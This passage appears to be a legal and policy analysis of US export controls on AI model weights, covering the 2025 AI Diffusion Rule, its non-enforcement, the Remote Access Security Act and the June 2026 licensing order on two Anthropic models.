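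BIS was particularly concerned about American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Suppose a Singaporean company's subsidiary, incorporated in Delaware, rents chips in Virginia and trains a model. The subsidiary is not a foreign person, so giving it the weights in Virginia is not an export, but it can then send them to Singapore in minutes. BIS warned that if it did, the company that rented out the chips might have aided and abetted a violation.

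In its 2009 opinion, BIS had told a cloud company that the company was not the exporter of its customers' results and did not have to ask about the customers' nationality. BIS did not withdraw that opinion when it issued red flag 28, but it did expect providers to find out where certain customers had their headquarters and what they planned to do with their models. WilmerHale noted that aiding a violation is a strict liability offense, so a provider can be liable without intending any wrongdoing. ArentFox Schiff thought the red flag could greatly expand the EAR's reach over training services sold inside the United States, depending on the new administration's position.

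### Objections to a compute threshold

BIS acknowledged that operations were only a proxy and said it would consider better measures as they became available. The evidence it cited held for a fixed architecture, but developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It reported that on many standard tests V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with more than ten times as many operations.

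The best argument for counting training operations is that the alternatives are harder to apply. A company cannot run benchmarks on a model before training it, and different tests can rank the same models differently. With an operation count, a developer can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. This is a good reason to use the count to decide which models to examine more closely. It is a less convincing reason to exempt every model below the threshold, since a closed model trained efficiently with 9 × 10^25 operations would have needed no license under 4E091, however capable it was.

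Specialized models show the same problem. One of BIS's examples of danger was a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help non-experts make weapons. Such models have generally needed far less computing power than large language models, so most would have been outside the entry. BIS said it wanted to address only the starkest risks at the frontier, and that controls on general-purpose models behind it would fail because foreign developers would offer equivalents. The second reason is weaker for a specialized model with no foreign equivalent.

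The count also left out computing done after training. Some models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, which can make them more capable without any more training operations. BIS could reply that a thief would still need enough chips to run the model that way, and that its chip controls addressed this.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise it over time, and the floor would have raised it automatically as open models improved. But if companies had stopped publishing strong models, the floor would have stayed where it was while ordinary commercial models passed 10^26 operations, and BIS would have had to amend the rule to exempt them.

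## January 2025: which people and institutions could have received the weights

If 4E091 covered a model, BIS required a license to send its weights to any other country or to show them to a foreign person in the United States. Without a license, some organizations could still receive a copy under a license exception, and some employees could see the weights at work under an exclusion for deemed exports. The exception and the exclusion both depended on where an organization had its headquarters, not on why someone wanted the weights, so BIS gave safety testing and academic research no special treatment.

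BIS announced two days before the May 15, 2025 compliance date that it would not enforce the rule, so exporters never had to follow these provisions. Their effects on particular researchers are therefore hypothetical.

### The partner destinations

BIS gave favorable treatment to organizations from 18 foreign destinations. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The official list also includes the United States, which matters for American organizations with offices abroad. BIS said it chose destinations whose governments had taken measures to keep advanced technology from being diverted to unauthorized users, and whose firms were likely to put advanced models to economically valuable use.

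The list omitted Switzerland, India, Israel and Singapore, all of which have substantial AI research. It also omitted 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, including Austria, Poland and Portugal. The list was stricter than some other BIS rules. For example, Switzerland and India belong to Country Group A:5, whose nationals get easier treatment under the ordinary rules on foreign laboratories.

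If the government of a country outside the list gave the United States assurances about protecting chips, BIS could raise the country's chip quota by up to 100 percent. This would not have helped the country's researchers obtain weights, because the assurances had no effect under the provisions on weights.

### Receiving a copy under License Exception AIA

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), in section 740.27, applied to advanced chips as well as weights. It was the only license exception available for 4E091. Under the text in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, an organization could receive weights without a license if it met three conditions:

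1. The organization or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in the United States or a partner destination.
2. The organization was outside Macau and Country Group D:5, a group of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China.
3. The weights would be stored in a facility that complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of BIS's security guidelines for data centers.

Under the first condition, a British company's laboratory in Singapore could receive weights, but a Singaporean company's laboratory in London could not. The regulation was worded loosely enough that the London laboratory might have argued that it had its own headquarters in Britain. However, BIS explained in its introduction to the rule that the exception was unavailable if either the organization or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed destinations.

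BIS looked at parent companies because, according to reports it cited, Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy chips they could not buy directly. But the location of an organization's headquarters is a crude guide to how well it protects its files. A Swiss university with excellent security would have failed the exception's first condition, so its security would not have been considered.

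BIS designed the exception largely for companies running models abroad. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) described it as an exception for "deployments", and BIS believed that American developers might need to store models overseas to serve foreign customers well. An American developer could therefore have kept a controlled model in its own data center in Singapore if the data center met the security conditions. But the National University of Singapore would have needed a license to receive the same files.

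BIS wrote the security guidelines for data centers that wanted advance approval to receive large numbers of chips. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* summarizes the main requirements, which cover ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity. They include compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security levels for cloud services. According to the security company Coalfire's *Cyber Risk Advisory*, an outside assessor had to attest to a data center's compliance every year.

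Few university departments or small auditing groups could meet standards like these on their own machines. They might have been able to rent space, because the exception did not require recipients to own the facility or BIS to approve it in advance. Compliance with the three paragraphs was also not due until January 15, 2026, so a recipient could apparently have used the exception for the first eight months without meeting them.

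The exception required little paperwork for weights. Chip buyers had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to organizations from outside the listed destinations, and for large orders the exporter had to send BIS the certification. Neither requirement applied to weights, so a developer could have sent a copy to a qualifying British institute without telling BIS.

### How BIS would have judged a license application

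An organization that could not use the exception needed a license. Published summaries differ on how BIS would have judged license applications. Mondaq's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* describes them as "generally subject to a presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would refuse unless the applicant gave it a good reason to approve. According to Perkins Coie, that presumption applied only to recipients headquartered outside the partner destinations.

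The disagreement probably comes from an inconsistency in BIS's introduction to the rule. In one passage BIS wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" for weights. On the next page it wrote that it would presume approval for partner destinations and denial for all others.

The regulation itself is closer to the second passage. Under section 742.6(b)(14), which AGORA reproduces, BIS would presume denial for end users that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed destinations. The section sets no policy for anyone else. BIS would have had little reason to single out those users if it had meant to presume denial for everyone, so the reference to "every license application" was most likely a drafting mistake. A university in Toronto could reasonably have expected approval, although the regulation did not promise it.

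The regulation and the introduction also differ on whether location or headquarters counts. The introduction suggests approval for a Swiss company's laboratory in London, because the UK is a partner destination, but the regulation sets a presumption of denial because the laboratory's parent is headquartered in Switzerland. Only the regulation is binding, so the laboratory should have expected a refusal.

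The foreign direct product rule for weights, which covered certain models trained abroad, also causes confusion by referring exporters to section 742.6(b)(10). That section contains the review policy for chips, and its provisions do not mention 4E091. BIS made clear in its introduction that foreign-made weights would get the same review as American ones.

The licensing policy was stricter for weights than for chips. An Indian company applying to import advanced chips would have had a presumption of approval until India reached its national quota for 2025 to 2027. The same company would have faced a presumption of denial if it applied for even one copy of a controlled model's weights. A quota on weights would have been meaningless because one copy is enough to make more.

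The review policy mattered to organizations in partner destinations mainly if they could not meet the storage conditions. A French laboratory without access to a suitable data center could not have used the exception after January 2026, but its American supplier could still have applied for a license. BIS could then have set security conditions suited to the laboratory.

### The exclusion for permanent employees

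Section 742.6(a)(13), which imposed the worldwide license requirement, excluded deemed exports and deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of certain organizations. As with the exception, the organization or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or a partner destination. The exclusion covered showing weights to a foreign employee in California, or to an Indian employee of a British company in London, but not sending a copy to another country.

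The section takes its definition of these employees from BIS's *Activities that are not deemed reexports*. Someone qualifies by being employed by the organization for at least a year. A contract worker can also qualify by meeting all of these conditions:

- The contract is long-term, and the person works at the organization's facilities or wherever it assigns them.
- The organization directs the work and decides the person's schedule and duties.
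- The person works full time and exclusively for the organization.
- The person signs a certification promising not to disclose the organization's confidential information.

If a staffing agency supplied the worker, the agency must have no other role in the work and no unauthorized access to controlled technology.

This exclusion applied whatever the employee's nationality. BIS probably wrote it this way because American AI companies employ many foreign researchers and would otherwise have needed a license for each one who handled controlled weights. However, BIS also controlled 4E091 for anti-terrorism reasons, and the exclusion did not remove the separate license requirement this created for Iran, Syria and North Korea. An Iranian citizen without a green card would therefore probably have needed a license even as a permanent employee.

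A researcher's terms of employment could matter more than the work. A foreign postdoctoral researcher with a two-year contract at an American university would have qualified, but a visiting researcher working on the same experiment, there for six months and paid by an Indian university, would not have.

Outside auditors could hardly have qualified as a developer's contract workers, because contract workers had to work exclusively for the developer and take its instructions, and an auditor who does that is not independent. A freelance auditor with several clients would have failed the exclusivity requirement for each client.

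An auditor on the permanent staff of an American or British auditing organization had a better argument for access without a license. The exclusion required the employer to have its headquarters in a listed destination, but its text did not require the employer to own the weights. Read literally, the exclusion would have let a British institute's permanent staff inspect weights at a developer's office in California without a license.

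BIS borrowed the definition from rules about organizations sharing technology with their own employees, so it may have intended to cover only developers' staff. The broader, literal reading is better, because BIS used equally broad wording in its introduction. But a cautious developer would probably have asked BIS before relying on that reading, since a mistake would have meant exporting the weights without a license.

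### Four requests for the same weights

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and four researchers wanted the weights of an American closed-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. No model with published weights is powerful enough to exempt it from control.

For example, a Chinese citizen without a green card might have a permanent job at the American laboratory that built the model and want to open the weight files at work. This would be a deemed export to China, which ordinarily needs a license, but the exclusion applies because the laboratory has its headquarters in the United States and the job has no end date. If the employee downloaded the files while visiting family in Beijing, that would be an ordinary export to China, which neither the exclusion nor License Exception AIA allows. The exclusion would not cover a Chinese intern hired for the summer, even if the intern opened the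 files in California.

An Indian professor is spending six months at an American university, which has a copy of the weights on loan from the developer. An Indian university still employs and pays her. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explicitly say that the deemed-export rules cover visiting scholars and researchers, so showing her the files counts as an export to India. Because her employer is Indian, she fails the employment test and License Exception AIA is unavailable. The American university would have to apply for a license.

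The university could argue that the regulation does not presume denial because the university is the real end user and has its headquarters in the United States. This argument has some merit, since the regulation refers to an end user's headquarters and an individual has none. But BIS's introduction bases the policy on destination, and the researcher's destination is India, so the university should expect a refusal. It could bring her within the exclusion by hiring her for at least a year. Otherwise, she could send prompts to the model and read her colleagues' results, but not inspect the weights.

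If an evaluator at a British government institute wants a copy in London, sending it is an ordinary export, which the exclusion for employees does not cover. License Exception AIA does cover it, because the institute has its headquarters in Britain and London is outside the excluded locations. The exception's wording does not limit it to companies. BIS expressly limited another exception in the same rule, for chip manufacturing, to private-sector users because it wanted to exclude foreign governments.

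The institute could therefore receive the copy without a license if it stored the weights in a compliant facility. If it had no such facility, the developer could apply for a license, with a good chance of approval. Once the copy was in London, the institute's permanent employees could use it regardless of nationality, unless the anti-terrorism control covered them. An Indian academic on a three-month visit would need separate permission. The exception only removed a legal obstacle, so the institute could not compel the developer to send the weights.

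A university in Zurich that wanted a copy of the weights for its own researchers would fail the headquarters test, even if it rented a compliant data center in Germany. The developer would have to apply for a license and would face a presumption of denial. The university could try to overcome that presumption with evidence of strong security and a limited research plan, but BIS did not indicate how much evidence would be enough.

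A Swiss professor could not avoid the problem by going to London to study the British institute's copy. Showing him the weights there would be a deemed reexport to Switzerland, and his employer is headquartered in Zurich. But if the American developer had an office in Zurich, it could store the weights in a compliant facility in the city and let its permanent staff there work on them.

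## May 2025 to May 2026: a rule on the books that nobody enforced

On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it was abandoning the rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later.

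The government did not repeal the rule in May 2025, though people often say it did. Removing a regulation takes another regulation, and BIS did not issue one until November 2026. For those 18 months, 4E091, the control-list entry for closed model weights, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations along with its license requirement and License Exception AIA. In a January 2026 House debate, Representative Gabe Amo mistakenly spoke of Donald Trump "repealing the rule" (Congressional Record, 2026).

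BIS added to the confusion by wording its press release inconsistently. The web version said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said "initiated". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noticed the difference when it examined the announcement a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports Commerce's explanation that it had only begun the process, and that the rule would remain in the Code until the process was finished.

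It was also unclear how much of the rule BIS meant to remove. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) traced it to the same rulemaking as the Diffusion Rule and quoted the government's regulatory agenda, which described rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. Developers could not tell from this whether those portions included the control on model weights.

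### The argument was mostly about chips

BIS said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Industry and foreign governments had made similar complaints. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had opposed the rule since its announcement. The European Commission had objected in January 2025 that the rule restricted chip exports to some EU members.

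The press release does not mention weights. The complaint about burdens is weak when applied to weights, because the rule covered few if any existing models and did not restrict API access. The diplomatic complaint is stronger, because the rule was even stricter on weights than on chips for countries such as Poland and Switzerland.

The Biden administration had called the rule "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", as quoted by the research company Kharon. It argued for controlling weights because nobody can recall a leaked copy, and the May 2025 announcement did not address this argument. In the House debate, Amo conceded that the rule was "not perfect" but objected that the Trump administration had dropped it without a replacement. He was talking about chips, but his objection applies even more strongly to weights. When BIS stopped enforcing the new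 rules, the older licensing rules for chips stayed in force, but no older entry covered weights.

### What an exporter could rely on

Shortly after the announcement, the law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that the text of the regulations was unchanged but that 4E091 had "effectively been removed". The firm was right about what BIS would do. GAO found a year later that Commerce was still operating as though the rule were gone.

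The regulations still required a license, however, despite the promise not to enforce the rule. Suppose that in September 2025 a developer sent a covered model's weights to a university in Zurich without one. BIS would not have acted at the time, but the law firm Pillsbury pointed out in May 2026 that ECRA has a five-year limitation period. A later administration with a different view of the rule could therefore have brought a case until September 2030.

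The university might have faced legal risk too. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from using, storing, lending, transferring or servicing an item they know was exported in violation of the regulations. If the September transfer was a violation, a scholar in Zurich who knew the facts could have committed another one by running the model. Pillsbury mentioned this prohibition as a complication for companies deciding how much risk to take.

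The developer would have had a decent defense, because it had done what the responsible agency publicly said it would tolerate. Few officials would probably have wanted to bring a case against a company for sending weights to a Swiss university. But the developer would have had to raise the defense after sending the weights and at its own expense, whereas a license would have settled the question beforehand.

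GAO's decision weakened the defense somewhat. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. On May 12, 2026, GAO answered that Commerce had to submit the decision not to enforce, because it was final, applied to everyone and removed obligations that the Diffusion Rule had created. Commerce did not have to submit the planned rescission, which was not yet a final action.

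Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO distinguished the policy from cases in which an agency had done only that. When the Department of Education eased penalties for student borrowers for twelve months, for example, payments stayed due and interest kept accruing. Under the May 2025 policy, however, the license requirements no longer had any effect in practice. GAO also cited Commerce's statement that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal change.

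GAO's decision implied that exporters had been relying on a policy that had not legally taken effect. It did not make BIS start enforcing the rule, and Pillsbury saw no change in the bureau's stated position. Congress could have voted to disapprove the policy, but the resolution would have needed the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking transactions against the unenforced rule. A developer could send weights to a British government institute by meeting the conditions of License Exception AIA, which was still in the regulations. To send them to the Zurich university, a cautious developer would have had to ask BIS for a license under a rule that BIS had said it would not enforce, and the written policy was still to presume denial.

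### Controls that still applied to weights

Even an exporter who treated 4E091 as gone might still have needed a license. If unpublished weights are technology at all, removing 4E091 would have returned them to EAR99, and EAR99 items still need a license for some destinations, recipients and uses.

Embargoes restrict sending them to countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The Entity List restricts sending them to the organizations on it, which include Chinese universities and research institutes. Part 744 of the EAR also contains "catch-all" controls, which can apply to items that are not on the control list. An exporter needs a license if it knows that an item will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles, or that it is going to a military-intelligence user in a country these rules cover, such as China.

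These controls depend on who the recipient is and what the exporter knows about the work. Sending model weights to a French professor who studies how a model represents grammar would not normally trigger any of them. Sending the same weights to a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List could require a license, even for identical research. BIS could still send a developer an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

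BIS published three guidance documents with the May 2025 announcement. One of them, a policy statement about advanced chips used to train AI, has some bearing on access to models. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, BIS warned that a supplier may need a license to provide chips to a cloud provider that will train a model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, if the supplier knows that the model is for weapons or military intelligence. Americans who provide "any support or service" for such training may also need a license under the same condition.

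The statement does not cover people who query or inspect a finished American model. It could matter for fine-tuning through an interface, because the developer is then training a model for a customer. An American developer that knowingly fine-tuned a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency would be providing support of this kind, even if the weights never left its servers. Ordinary safety researchers would have nothing to fear from the statement, although a developer might ask Chinese researchers more questions about the purpose of their work. BIS warned companies against "self-blinding", meaning deliberately avoiding information that would show they need a license.

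### The Remote Access Security Act

While the Diffusion Rule was not being enforced, members of Congress were trying to give BIS explicit power over remote use, which the agency's cloud opinions had generally left outside export controls. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) states that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access".

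The bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting chips they could not legally buy. Representative Mike Lawler, its sponsor, told the House that the Chinese Communist Party could still use American technology through the cloud. Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the same debate that nobody should be able to rent what they are not allowed to buy.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the US House passed it, would add "remote access" to what the government can control under ECRA. The bill defines this as a foreign person gaining access to an item subject to US jurisdiction through a network connection, from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Negligent access would count, although the bill would not lower the standard of intent for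 criminal liability.

The bill would authorize Commerce to write regulations, and nothing would change for users until it did. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. Some descriptions make the bill sound more immediate than it is. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes it as prohibiting remote access to controlled items without a license, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) suggests that it would cut off adversaries' access.

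The House text is broad enough to cover AI models as well as chips. ECRA's "items" include software and technology, so if a hosted model is either of these, remote access could include sending it prompts over the internet, or reading its activations or examining its weights through a terminal connected to a distant data center. The definition does not require the foreign person to be abroad, so a British auditor in a developer's San Francisco office could be accessing a model remotely if the servers were in Virginia.

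Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text contains no such list and applies to any "foreign person". Commerce could limit its regulations to those countries, and would probably begin with them, but the bill would also let it regulate a Canadian university's API access if the Secretary made the required finding.

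The Senate version, which McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, appears to be narrower. PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, a summary on a policy-tracking site, describes the bill as covering items on the Commerce Control List that foreign actors reach through rented cloud infrastructure. On that wording, the bill would not cover a model whose weights were not on the list, even if it covered the chips running the model.

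The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with only Republicans opposed, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). In February, *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Senate leaders to make the bill a priority. In June, Lawler offered the text as an amendment to a larger bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

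PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* listed the House bill as still with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, and the bill had apparently not become law by early December. If Congress does not enact it before the session ends in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The government had already restricted foreigners' remote use of two AI models under existing law, so it was disputed whether BIS had needed the new power.

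## June 2026: the order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

### A voluntary framework and two new models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities pass a threshold the agencies would set. A participating developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners.

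Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of new AI models. White House adviser David Sacks had secured this position, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). But the disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Officials had also floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept that idea out of the order, according to reporting by The Information described in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

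A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few approved organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing security flaws. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had tested Fable 5's safeguards.

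### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed an individual license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes this passage, which also mentions deemed exports and deemed reexports. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

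Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a provision of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other is a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in China, Russia and certain other countries. Lutnick cited that risk but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review points out. Lawyers immediately questioned whether using a hosted model is an export, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

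The order covered every foreign person, as the EAR defines the term, including the British institute, the European Commission, a French tourist in New York and an Anthropic engineer on a work visa. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* corrected a rumor that the order applied to Andrej Karpathy, an Anthropic researcher who has a green card. The words "any destination worldwide" added a second test, based on location. If using the model counts as an export, an American citizen who opened Fable 5 in a Paris hotel would also have needed a license.

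The June letter was much stricter than the January 2025 control on weights, which did not restrict API access and generally exempted American companies' permanent employees. Under the letter, the British institute needed a license to send Fable 5 a single prompt, and Anthropic needed one to let its own foreign staff use the model.

A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply with the order. The Irish Times published the report as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately.

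### Why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone

Late that evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said this was the only way to ensure compliance. The company later added that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The explanation is plausible for Fable 5. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these shows whether someone has an American passport or a green card. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have left the models open to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and it could not have checked their identity documents in an evening. Companies that had built Fable 5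 into their own products would have had to check their users too.

The explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, which only a few known organizations were using. Anthropic could perhaps have asked them to keep foreign employees away from the model, though Anthropic would have risked prosecution if one failed to do so. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

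The government may have wanted a complete shutdown anyway. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeats a report that officials originally meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the risks, and were not targeting Britain or Europe. If so, the rule about foreign nationals was mainly a way to get the models offline. Export law has no obvious provision for stopping an American company from serving Americans at home, but a ban on foreign users had the same effect because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans.

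### Competing accounts of the reason

The stated trigger was a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was and how the company had responded.

An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in reacting to the government's concerns.

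American officials were also concerned about China because they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access and later that it was a flaw in the models, according to New York Times reporting reproduced in longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). A developer can address the first problem by dropping a partner it should not have trusted and the second by repairing a safeguard, and neither remedy requires barring a British government evaluator.

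Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the software flaws involved were minor. It later found in tests that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best argument. Kimi is freely available, so a foreign intelligence service that wanted this ability already had access to it. The government could answer that one bypass suggests worse ones are possible, since Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually defeat Fable's safeguards broadly. But this is a reason for caution about releasing the model to anyone, because an American criminal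 could exploit a bypass as easily as a foreign one.

It is also unclear whether the government had approved the release. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and cleared it for launch only days beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account of a failed request to pause, unless different parts of the government gave Anthropic different messages or the request came after the approval.

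On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked who had evaluated the models, whether other developers' models had the same abilities, whether the government had first asked for a voluntary pause, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. They wanted answers by June 26.

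Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

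When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, which tests AI models and already had an agreement to test Anthropic's before release. Commerce had reportedly cleared the model days earlier, which would be odd if CAISI had found a risk serious enough to justify a worldwide ban. The short notice also suggests a hurried decision. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 order, a warning that puts considerable pressure on them to comply.

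### The partner list of June 26

Anthropic and the government negotiated almost daily. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for particular allies.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, this time to its chief compute officer, Tom Brown. The letter's main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees. According to Semafor, the change let Anthropic release the model to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

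He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic could therefore let a Canadian engineer on its staff work with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a license to let the same engineer work with Fable 5, the version it had made safer for the public. The table shows whether Anthropic needed a license to give each person access, on the government's view that access is an export.

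| Person | Mythos 5, June 12–26 | Mythos 5, June 26–30 | Fable 5, June 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer at Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| French analyst at a listed American company | Yes | No | Yes |
| French analyst at an unlisted American company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British government evaluator in London | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American professor in Ohio | No | No | No |

The American professor never needed a license, but she lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. She also could not use Mythos 5 unless her university was listed in the annex, because Anthropic restored the model only to organizations the government had approved. The annex was written as an exemption for certain foreign nationals, but in practice it determined which organizations could use Mythos 5 at all.

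Every organization on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A French citizen could use Mythos 5 while working for a listed American company but not for a French government laboratory. Under the January 2025 rule, access also depended partly on a person's employer, but the test was public, so a foreign university could work out whether it qualified. The government does not appear to have published any criteria for the June list.

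A foreign institute that was not on the list could only wait for Anthropic to obtain a license for it. Lutnick had explained in his first letter how the company should apply, but the government normally has up to 90 days to decide an application, and the episode lasted 18 days. The public record does not show whether Anthropic applied for any licenses or whether BIS granted one.

OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models on the same day, without any reported export order. It had previewed the models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, describe this as letting the administration screen the models' users. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and expected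 to release the models more widely within weeks.

OpenAI's arrangement had much the same effect on foreign researchers as the list for Mythos 5, but it left them less to challenge. Anthropic's customer could sue over a government order. OpenAI had agreed to the limits, so a researcher it left out had no license to apply for and no agency decision to contest.

### The withdrawal of June 30

On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that exports, including deemed exports, no longer needed a license. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

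The withdrawal letter lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

1. to look for security risks proactively and address them;
2. to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
3. to inform the government of malicious activity.
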